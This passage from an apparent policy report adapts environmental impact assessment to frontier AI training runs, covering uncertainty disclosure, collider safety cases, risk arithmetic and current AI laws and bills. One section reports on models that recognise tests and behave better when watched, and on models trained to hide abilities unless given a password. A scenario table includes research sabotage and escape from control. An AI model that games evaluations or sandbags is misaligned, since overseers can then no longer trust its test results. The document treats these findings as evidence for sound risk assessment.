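Some gaps are just missing numbers, such as the share of safeguard failures that have a common cause. The developer knows what to measure and how, so the statement should give the range of plausible values and the cost of narrowing it.

Sometimes the cause of an effect is unknown. For instance, nobody can yet say why reward-seeking grew during o3's training but didn't appear in Olmo 3. A range is less useful here, because an assessor with the wrong explanation will extrapolate the wrong trend. It would be better to give a separate forecast for each explanation that fits the evidence.

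Experts can also disagree after looking at much the same evidence, as METR and Anthropic seem to have done over Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. More tests might not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what counts as crossing the threshold. The assessment should present both views and say whether the decision depends on which one is right.

Then there are effects that nobody has thought of. Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms and society, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this group may be "quite large" for AI, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Sandvig said that many computing scandals involved results no one had wanted, and doubted that an impact assessment would have foreseen all of them. Before the experiment with the owls, for instance, few assessors would have listed strings of numbers as a way for one model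 to pass a trait to another. No such effect can be listed for the example run, because naming it would move it to another category. The developer can only report who looked for overlooked harms and for how long, and keep looking after release.

### From the worst case to the credible case

American agencies have had three different rules about missing information. The first dates from 1978, when the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw impact statements, issued binding regulations. If an agency lacked important information about possible harm and could not get it at a tolerable cost, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk. If it went ahead, it had to describe the worst case and its probability. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to consider a supertanker losing its whole cargo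 of oil in Galveston Bay.

Agencies and businesses complained, and the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced the rule. It said that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new version, an agency still had to get the missing information if it was essential to a choice among alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get it, the impact statement had to include four things:

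1. a statement that the information was missing;
2. an explanation of why it mattered;
3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the effects, using methods generally accepted among scientists.

The agency still had to consider low-probability catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not "pure conjecture", and stayed within the rule of reason. In the breeder reactor case, this court doctrine meant that an agency had to attempt a forecast but did not have to foresee the unforeseeable. Agencies could choose whether to state a probability. The Council also required them to report responsible opposing views, including minority opinions that had scientific support.

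Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, reads the 1986 rule as setting a probability threshold below which an agency could leave out an effect. The Council had rejected a similar reading, agreeing with a commenter that credibility was a standard for the evidence and that the duty began whenever information was missing. The rule's text supports the Council, because it sets no minimum probability. In practice, though, an agency could still ignore an unlikely disaster by saying that the evidence for it wasn't credible.

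In *Robertson*, the ski resort case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the change. It held that the Act itself had never required a worst-case analysis, and it deferred to the new rule partly because the old one could distort decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

The Council on Environmental Quality removed all its regulations, including the 1986 rule, effective 11 April 2025. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order in which President Carter told the Council to issue binding rules, and the Council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without that order. Its reasoning did not concern catastrophes. The Council received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made the removal final in January 2026 without changes.

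Each agency now follows its own procedures. The Department of Energy's *DOE NEPA Procedures* (2025) says that the department "should make clear" when it lacks information and can't get it at a reasonable cost. The section doesn't mention low-probability catastrophes or call for a summary of the evidence or opposing views. The Department of the Interior (2026) has moved most of its procedures into a handbook outside the federal code.

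### Which AI scenarios would pass

The 1986 test is no longer binding, but it is still a good way to sort AI scenarios. The older worst-case rule would be nearly useless for this, because the worst case for almost any frontier model is that everybody dies. Every assessment would contain much the same paragraph, and a regulator could not use it to choose between the example run and one a tenth of the size.

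| Scenario | Evidence | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to attack hospitals | Public reports of bank breaches with an open-weight model; tests on simulated networks | Yes, as an ordinary effect |
| A novice makes a known virus | No clear uplift in a laboratory trial, large uplift in a computer-based one | Yes, with both results reported |
| A thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards | Models have taken over a hardened test network; retraining removes refusals cheaply | Yes |
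| The model behaves well in tests, then sabotages the developer's research | Experiments on o3 and other models | Probably, at least for limited damage |
| A later model escapes all control and kills everyone | Experiments for some early steps, theory and expert opinion for the rest | Disputed |
| The model finds new physics and destroys the planet | None | No |

The fifth scenario is the disputed one, because no AI has done anything like it. The Council accepted theoretical approaches as well as observations, and it took "scientific" to mean that the evidence came from methodical study of some kind. The lack of precedent therefore doesn't by itself make the scenario conjecture, as a sceptic might claim. But the Council also required that scientists generally accept the approach, and they don't agree on how to reason about systems far more capable than any that exist.

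An assessor could still include the scenario by going through it step by step and marking where the experimental evidence ends. There is evidence that models sometimes act against instructions and that some can break into networks, but much less about whether a model could keep itself running for months while people tried to shut it down. A regulator could then ask for tests of that step, which would be more useful than arguing about the whole scenario.

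### The collider that might have eaten the Earth

Particle physicists faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine, and critics feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the reassurances about this risk changed.

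In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might, under certain assumptions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, replied in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate at once through a process called Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned another study. That study, published in 2008, relied partly on the fact that very dense stars have survived long bombardment by cosmic rays.

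This doesn't mean the collider was dangerous, and it has since run for years without a catastrophe. But the conclusion that it was safe stayed the same while the reasons for it kept changing. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the safety reports, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

Johnson identifies two difficulties in assessing the risk of CERN's experiment that apply almost unchanged to AI. First, most of the people who understood the risk wanted the experiment. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division, and about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. Second, the reviewers needed knowledge that only the experiment could provide, such as whether Hawking radiation exists. Similarly, most of the people who understand a frontier training run work for the developer or a rival, and the best evidence about the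 finished model comes from training it.

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US government in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that the government needed an environmental impact statement for its part in the project. They feared black holes, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into more of themselves) and magnetic monopoles, which they thought could start another runaway reaction. The government relied on a CERN review that found "no basis for any concerns".

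In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did not have to decide who was right, because she dismissed the suit on the ground that American involvement was too small to be a "major Federal action". The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but said that Congress had not passed the Act so that people could hold that debate in federal court.

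The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that Wagner had no standing to sue because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. It added that an American impact statement would have changed nothing, since CERN controlled the machine and was not a party to the case.

A suit against the example run would probably fail even sooner, unless the run needed a federal permit. Even with a permit system, a plaintiff would have to show a credible threat of harm, which is hardest for the least understood catastrophes. The public therefore can't count on a court to find the gaps in an assessment, and the permit authority has to look for them itself.

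### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the figure in the report. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does. If the first is one in a million, the second is 1% and the third is one in a thousand, then

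P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility that the report is wrong. More decimal places in the report's own calculation would hardly affect the total.

Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although they have every reason to be careful. The argument in one safety paper for an earlier collider, the RHIC in New York State, had about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far above the paper's calculated risk of two in a billion a year.

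That collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless. But if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers corrected the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws among the theory, the model built from it, and the calculation. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction that produced much of the energy. In AI, the 2022 scaling-law paper contained a calculation error because its fitting program stopped too soon. An assessor who assumes that three safeguards fail independently may have the wrong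 model. The assumption that an AI model lacks any ability it doesn't show in tests is closer to a theory, and it could also be wrong.

The last two numbers in the formula are guesses, and small changes to them affect the result a lot. The table gives the total risk per million when the report's own estimate is one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
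|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 10% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

But leaving the numbers out is a worse guess, because a developer who reports one in a million as the final answer assumes that its argument can't be wrong or that no harm would follow if it were. To keep the total in the formula below two in a million with a 1% chance of a flaw, the developer would have to argue that the risk would be no more than about one in 10,000 even if its reasoning failed.

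The philosopher Huw Price replies more generally in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, because that is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

A harder objection is that the formula might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. This answer works less well for AI, because there are plausible ways for a training run to cause great harm, and also some ways for not training to do so, such as leaving the lead to a careless rival. An assessor should therefore apply the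 formula to the no-action forecast too. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on the blog Reflective Altruism, describes a related argument in which a 1% chance of extremely high stakes outweighs any number of credible models that imply low ones. If an assessment's conclusion depends on such a 1% chance, the assessor should explain where the figure came from and show what the conclusion would be at 0.1%.

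The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a million as long as either is sound. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail once in 10,000 times, and the total risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws are common to both, the total is about 2 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 collider study for using three arguments, each a backup in case the one before it failed. They still thought the study should not be treated as final. They also recommend having a "red" team try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue" team assesses the risk, with each team criticising the other.

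### Tests that give the wrong answer

Most arguments that a model is safe rely on tests, so the chance of a flaw includes the chance that the tests are misleading. They might be, because models can often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. The score is the chance of picking out the test when shown one test and one real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and a simple human baseline scored 92%. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses included a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor.

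A model's test results are less reliable if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained o3 not to deceive people or quietly break rules, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, they found that the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, so part of that fall might not carry over to real use.

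A forecast of a model's behaviour can be far off if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in the other 20% must then be 5%. If it recognised every test, the testers would see no misbehaviour, however it behaved outside the tests.

Tests can also understate what a model can do if the testers don't draw out its best performance. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues solved 95% of a set of beginners' hacking exercises by using better prompts, ordinary tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. The teams used different models, so technique doesn't explain the whole gap, but an assessor who relied on the 29% result would have badly underestimated what such systems could do.

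A model might even do badly on a test on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that retraining on a few good examples often restored it. This is encouraging, but testers need good examples and have to know which ability to look for.

These results are all more than a year old, and newer models are probably better at spotting tests. An assessment should therefore report how often the new model recognised that it was being tested, and treat any measured ability as a minimum.

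### What ordinary assessments disclose

Ordinary assessments are not a good example of how to state uncertainty. Tennøy, Kværner and Gjerstad (2006) studied 22 Norwegian cases and concluded that the reports poorly informed decision-makers about how uncertain the predictions were. Ronlyn Duncan (2008) examined the assessment of Basslink, an undersea power cable between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, and described how consultants and computer models can end up "burying uncertainty". These studies cover too few cases to establish how often assessments disclose uncertainty across the whole field. Still, a legal duty to identify uncertainties clearly doesn't ensure that assessors explain them well.

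Proponents are probably reluctant to admit gaps because they pay for the report and opponents can quote every gap it admits. A fixed format would help, because leaving a line blank would look worse than filling it in. Lenders already ask for something similar. Under the common standards for export-credit agencies, in an extract published by Italy's agency, SACE (2012), an assessment should cover the quality of its data, the key gaps, and the uncertainty in its predictions.

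### A statement for the example run

The statement below uses figures from the earlier chapters, and the rest is invented. Each line covers something the developer doesn't know and what difference it makes.

1. **Attacks on hospitals.** The best estimate is ten successful attacks in the first year, but anything from one or two to seventy is plausible. The permit assumes fewer than 20.
2. **Safeguards.** Nobody has measured how many failures have a common cause. Out of 1,000 attempts, 11 get through if the share is a tenth and 50 if it is half.
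3. **Novices.** The 22% success rate comes from four weeks of computer-based tasks. It may be wrong for laboratory work.
4. **Pleasing the grader.** Nobody knows how strongly this much reinforcement learning encourages it. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the effect is strong.
5. **Recognising tests.** The model identified 80% of its behaviour tests. The 1% rate of misbehaviour could therefore be 5% in ordinary use.
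6. **Hidden ability.** Hacking scores were still rising when the testers ran out of time. The true level is higher than the reported one.
7. **Disagreement.** The outside evaluator thinks that the model could speed up the developer's research considerably, while the developer doesn't. If the evaluator is right, internal use needs stricter limits.
8. **No-action forecast.** Other models would cause between 60% and 95% of the same harm. Not training would avoid between 40 and 5 units out of 100, before counting any delay.
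9. **Engineered epidemic.** The estimate is one in a million a year if the argument is sound. Allowing a 1% chance that it isn't, and a risk of one in a thousand in that case, gives 11 in a million.
10. **Harms not considered.** Six outside reviewers spent two weeks looking for harms missing from this assessment and found three. There are probably others, so the developer will repeat the search three months after release.

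The first line should worry the regulator, because the permit's limit of 20 lies well inside the range. To fix that, the developer would need better evidence or stronger safeguards, not more writing about uncertainty.

Some of the other gaps should not be in the final version. The 1986 rule required an agency to obtain information essential to choosing among alternatives if the cost was not exorbitant. A developer that has budgeted $225 million for chips can afford the tests that would reduce the uncertainty in the second and fourth lines, so it can't reasonably list either as unknown.

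## What current AI rules contain and whether assessments change decisions

No law in force would require the developer of the example run to write a statement like that. The EU's rules come closest, and several bills that members of the US Congress published in the second half of 2026 would require some of the same information. Each includes only some parts of an impact assessment.

### Rules in force and bills in Congress

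The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. The example run is planned at thirteen times the threshold, so the notice could be due before training starts. The developer must also document the model's design, data and tests, and assess and reduce serious risks. Under the Code of Practice, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report before release, describing those risks and its reasons for going ahead.

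California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to matter well beyond the state. Late amendments made New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, much like SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

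*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private assessors and set no binding federal safety standards.

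The table compares these rules with the parts of an EIA. The last column is based on the July text of FRONTIER, which Trahan revised in November. A dash marks a part that neither Hashim and colleagues nor the SAFE AI sponsors' announcement mentions.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Yes | From January 2027 | No, a draft | No, a bill | No, a bill |
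| First duty tied to a particular model | Notice, possibly before training | Report by release | Report by release | Tests before internal use | Licence before release | Report by release |
| Description | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Alternatives | Reasons for design choices only | No | No | – | – | No |
| Baseline | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Impacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
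| Mitigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Methods and assumptions | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| Uncertainties | Yes | No | No | – | – | Limits on the assessor's work |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Public consultation on the model | No | No | No | – | – | No |
| Public summary | Only where needed to manage the risk | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |

### The missing alternatives

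AI rules nearly always omit both alternatives and public consultation, though the EU has a weak substitute for the alternatives chapter. An annex to the AI Act requires the developer to document its key design choices, along with the rationale and assumptions behind them. A developer could satisfy this by explaining why it chose 400 billion active parameters, without forecasting what a smaller model would do. The authorities see the document only if they ask for it.

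European data protection law may require slightly more. Before a company processes personal data in a way that puts people at high risk, it must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A developer training a model on web pages about real people could therefore have to explain why less personal data would not be enough, but it would not have to explain why the model's purpose requires a run of 10^26 FLOP.

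The gap probably exists because these laws deal with a model that a company has built or has decided to build, and the regulator asks whether that model is safe enough. This approach can miss a better alternative. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the example run would bring 80 units of benefit and 60 of expected harm, while a run a tenth of the size would bring 70 and 10. Both would pass, although the large run would leave the public 20 units better off and the small one 60. The developer would never have to mention the small run.

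The July bill sets a better baseline. It excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's, which would prevent much of the drift in which five small steps add up to a large one. A less carefully drafted clause covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything people can get from an open-weight model is publicly available.

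SAFE AI has the provision closest to a choice among training runs. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs. CAISI could use this power to impose a smaller run, but the published descriptions include no requirement to compare it with the larger one first.

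Most of SAFE AI's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a developer could by then match the example run with about 2.7×10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and FRONTIER. The July text of FRONTIER lets the regulator raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, so the regulator could not adopt the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic recommends.

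In November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This wait resembles the delay option for the example run, except that it would apply between models and to every company.

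Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is plausible for requirements that need a large compliance staff, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a new competitor. It is less plausible for the waiting period, because the companies with the strongest models would have to wait most often.

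Other critics had accused Anthropic of asking for too little. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress in October to be much weaker than FRONTIER. Hashim considered the draft arguably worse than no bill, because it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The essay's proposed power to block training would answer part of that complaint if a bill included it.

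States could also supply what Congress leaves out, if federal law lets them. The June draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought the override made it do more harm than good. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. The July text of FRONTIER would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). But Hashim and colleagues report that the revised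 FRONTIER, like SAFE AI and MONITOR, leaves stronger state laws in place. California could add a duty to compare alternatives under the current version of any of these three bills.

### Whether an assessment changes the project

Adding that duty would be worthwhile only if assessments affect what people build. The low number of refusals suggests they seldom do. Roughly 6,500 projects were submitted under Australia's national environment law in its first twenty years, and ministers refused about two dozen. The refusal rate was tiny even after excluding the many projects that turned out not to need approval and those that developers withdrew.

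However, the refusal rate can be low whether or not assessments change developers' plans. Suppose developers plan 100 projects, 20 of them very harmful. Because they must publish an assessment, they drop eight of the 20, redesign eleven, and file one unchanged. The regulator refuses that one, about 1% of the 92 projects filed. Now suppose developers change nothing and file all 100, and the regulator refuses one of the harmful projects. The refusal rate is again 1%, but the other 19 harmful projects go ahead.

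To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at what happened to designs during the process. Serge Taylor, in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), studied the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers after the National Environmental Policy Act. The law brought environmental specialists into both agencies, and outside critics gave the specialists some leverage over the engineers, so the specialists could change plans before the public saw them. In Denmark, Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005) found that developers often improved projects during screening, partly because this could spare them a full assessment.

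John Ruple and Mark Capone (2016) compared American oil and gas projects as companies first proposed them with the versions the government approved, and found that the approved versions did less environmental damage. This is useful evidence, but the study had no control group, and a company that expects to make concessions might first ask for more than it wants. An AI developer could do the same by applying for 1.7×10^26 FLOP when it wanted 1.3×10^26, then presenting the smaller number as an improvement.

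Reviews of the wider research are less encouraging. Cashmore and colleagues (2004), in *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness*, concluded that EIA had only a limited role in design and approval decisions, mainly because assessors worked apart from the people making those decisions. Jay and colleagues (2007) also judged its influence on decisions fairly limited.

Both readings can be right, because assessments seem to produce many adjustments but few cancellations. In the example run, a duty to assess would probably lead the developer to buy a $550,000 data filter, and perhaps to keep the model's notes readable. The developer would be less likely to train a model a tenth of the size, unless the regulator could refuse permits and sometimes did.

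### Time, length and cost

The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that the 1,276 impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took American agencies an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5 years. Final statements averaged 661 pages. Congress responded in 2023 by setting limits of two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects, although agencies can extend the deadline.

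The assessment accounts for only part of that time, which also includes periods when an applicant is redesigning a road, looking for money or waiting for another permit. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) examined about 41,000 Forest Service decisions and found that understaffing, unstable budgets and slow applicants were common causes of delay. They also found that choosing a less demanding kind of review often didn't lead to a faster decision. The US Government Accountability Office (2014) reported that full statements made up less than 1% of environmental reviews under the Act, while about 95% of projects fell into categories exempt from detailed study.

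Even so, a typical American timetable of 3.5 years would be too slow for a training run. At the halving rate above, the compute needed to match the example model's performance would fall about 38-fold in that time, to 3.4×10^24 FLOP, so nobody would still want the original run by the time the agency finished studying it.

Writing the assessment would cost little compared with the example run's chips. The Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per impact statement between 2003 and 2012, and an average of $6.6 million. Those amounts are between 0.6% and 3% of the chips' cost. But if the model had two million customers each bringing in $25 a month, a 90-day wait would delay $150 million of income. The developer would never recover some of that income, because a model loses value as rivals catch up.

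Speed is therefore a serious objection, and a stronger one than the complaint about paperwork. A regulator could address much of it by preparing shared material in advance. Every developer needs the same figures on how fast hospitals install patches and what current models can do, so the regulator could publish them quarterly. The developer could also write its part while collecting data and training small models, which it has to do anyway. Small or familiar runs could go into an exempt category, as most projects do in American environmental review.

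### What happened when regulators assessed algorithms

Governments have already tried something similar on simpler systems. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, drew openly on environmental law to propose assessments of software that public agencies use to make decisions, such as who gets a welfare benefit. Before buying a system, an agency would assess it, publish the assessment, invite comments, and give outside researchers a way to study the system. People could also challenge the system's use.

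*Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Moss, Watkins and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society, warns that the impacts an assessor measures may not match the harms people suffer. An agency might report that its software wrongly rejects 2% of claims, but that rate is a poor measure of the harm to a family that can't pay its rent as a result. A count of "20 successful attacks on hospitals" has the same problem, because one attack might delay a few appointments and another might close an emergency department for a month. The paper also argues that an assessment holds nobody to account unless some institution can judge it and impose consequences.

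In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst asked how companies would respond to a duty to assess the impacts of their algorithms. The law has to leave a company some discretion because only the company knows its system well. Its lawyers then worry that anything it writes down could be used as evidence in court. Staff learn to describe risks vaguely, and managers treat the completed form as the goal. Selbst drew on research into how American companies responded to civil rights law. Many set up anti-discrimination policies and complaint offices, and courts came to accept these as signs of compliance, sometimes without checking whether they reduced discrimination.

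SAFE AI could further discourage candid assessments, because it would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. If a developer wrote "the model might break into a hospital's computers" and the model then did so, the hospital's lawyers could use that sentence as evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for liability as the backstop that gives other duties consequences. A regulator might reconcile liability with candor by letting courts treat a failure to look for a risk more harshly than an honest forecast of one.

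Selbst still supported impact assessments. Their first aim, getting companies to prevent harm early, would be hard to achieve at first, but their second, recording what companies know so that legislators can write better rules, doesn't require every company to comply fully. Anthropic's risk reports give this some support. Its survey of 16 employees was poor evidence, but METR could explain why only because Anthropic had written up the survey and shown METR the details. Selbst also advised regulators to collect information at points where developers naturally pause. For a training run, checkpoints and the start of post-training would be good candidates.

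Since 2020, Canada's directive on automated decision-making has required federal departments to complete an impact assessment questionnaire before they put a system into service, and to publish the result. The score from the questionnaire places the system in one of four levels. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

A department that reports enough precautions can deduct 15% from its score. A system at 58% of the maximum would be in the third level, but the deduction takes it below 50% and into the second, where the software may make decisions without human involvement. This gives departments a reason to take precautions, but also to report ones they haven't taken.

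The Canadian form has dozens of questions, including one on whether the department considered alternatives that don't use automation. A department can answer yes without describing any of them, so a requirement to address alternatives can produce almost no comparison. By the spring of 2024, the public register held only about 20 assessments, while the researcher Joanna Redden had counted about 300 automated tools in the federal government. Many of those tools were older than the directive or didn't make decisions about people, so the gap doesn't measure how many departments broke the rules.

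Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or had decided it didn't apply. A compute threshold is cruder than that definition, but someone other than the developer can check whether a training run meets it.

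### When an assessment has a chance

This mixed record suggests, but does not prove, that an assessment has more effect when it comes before the main commitment, someone independent reviews it, the public can read it, and the authority has to explain its decision.

AI rules are weakest on timing. Under SB 53, the public report on the example model could appear on the day of release, 128 days after pretraining began and long after the developer had spent its $225 million. The FRONTIER bill has one duty that can come before training. A large developer must have a current registration to develop a frontier model, but registration requires only its name, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, while the chips cost $3 million a day. FRONTIER's private assessors must report at least every six months, so an entire run like the example could fit between two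 reports. The EU's early notice is more useful because the Commission learns that a large run is coming while it may still have time to ask questions.

In an emergency, FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development as well as release. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that a suspension would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet would probably not support such a finding.

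The American bills improve on the state laws most in independent review. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to hire any. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits, with models examined before companies use or sell them. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

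Under FRONTIER, the developer would choose its assessor, as the proponent of a dam usually chooses its consultants. The assessor would need a licence and proof of independence from the industry, and could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. SAFE AI would use government evaluators instead. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government evaluators could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a requirement to test before release would be limited by CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could examine four models a month and companies finished six, it would have to delay some or approve them without proper testing.

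Enacted laws meet the publication condition better than any other. California requires published reports, and New York soon will. FRONTIER would make a developer describe and justify each redaction and give the regulator the full text, which is a better rule on secrecy than Espoo's. The EU gets more detailed reports than California but keeps most of them from the public. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, SAFE AI would also increase transparency. In that release, Celeste Maloy, SAFE AI's Republican sponsor, says companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

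The EU Code requires the developer to explain why it thinks the risk is acceptable. Under the EU's directive on environmental assessment, the authority must also publish the main reasons for its decision, whether it approves or refuses the project. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary would have to give reasons for stopping a model but not for letting one go ahead.
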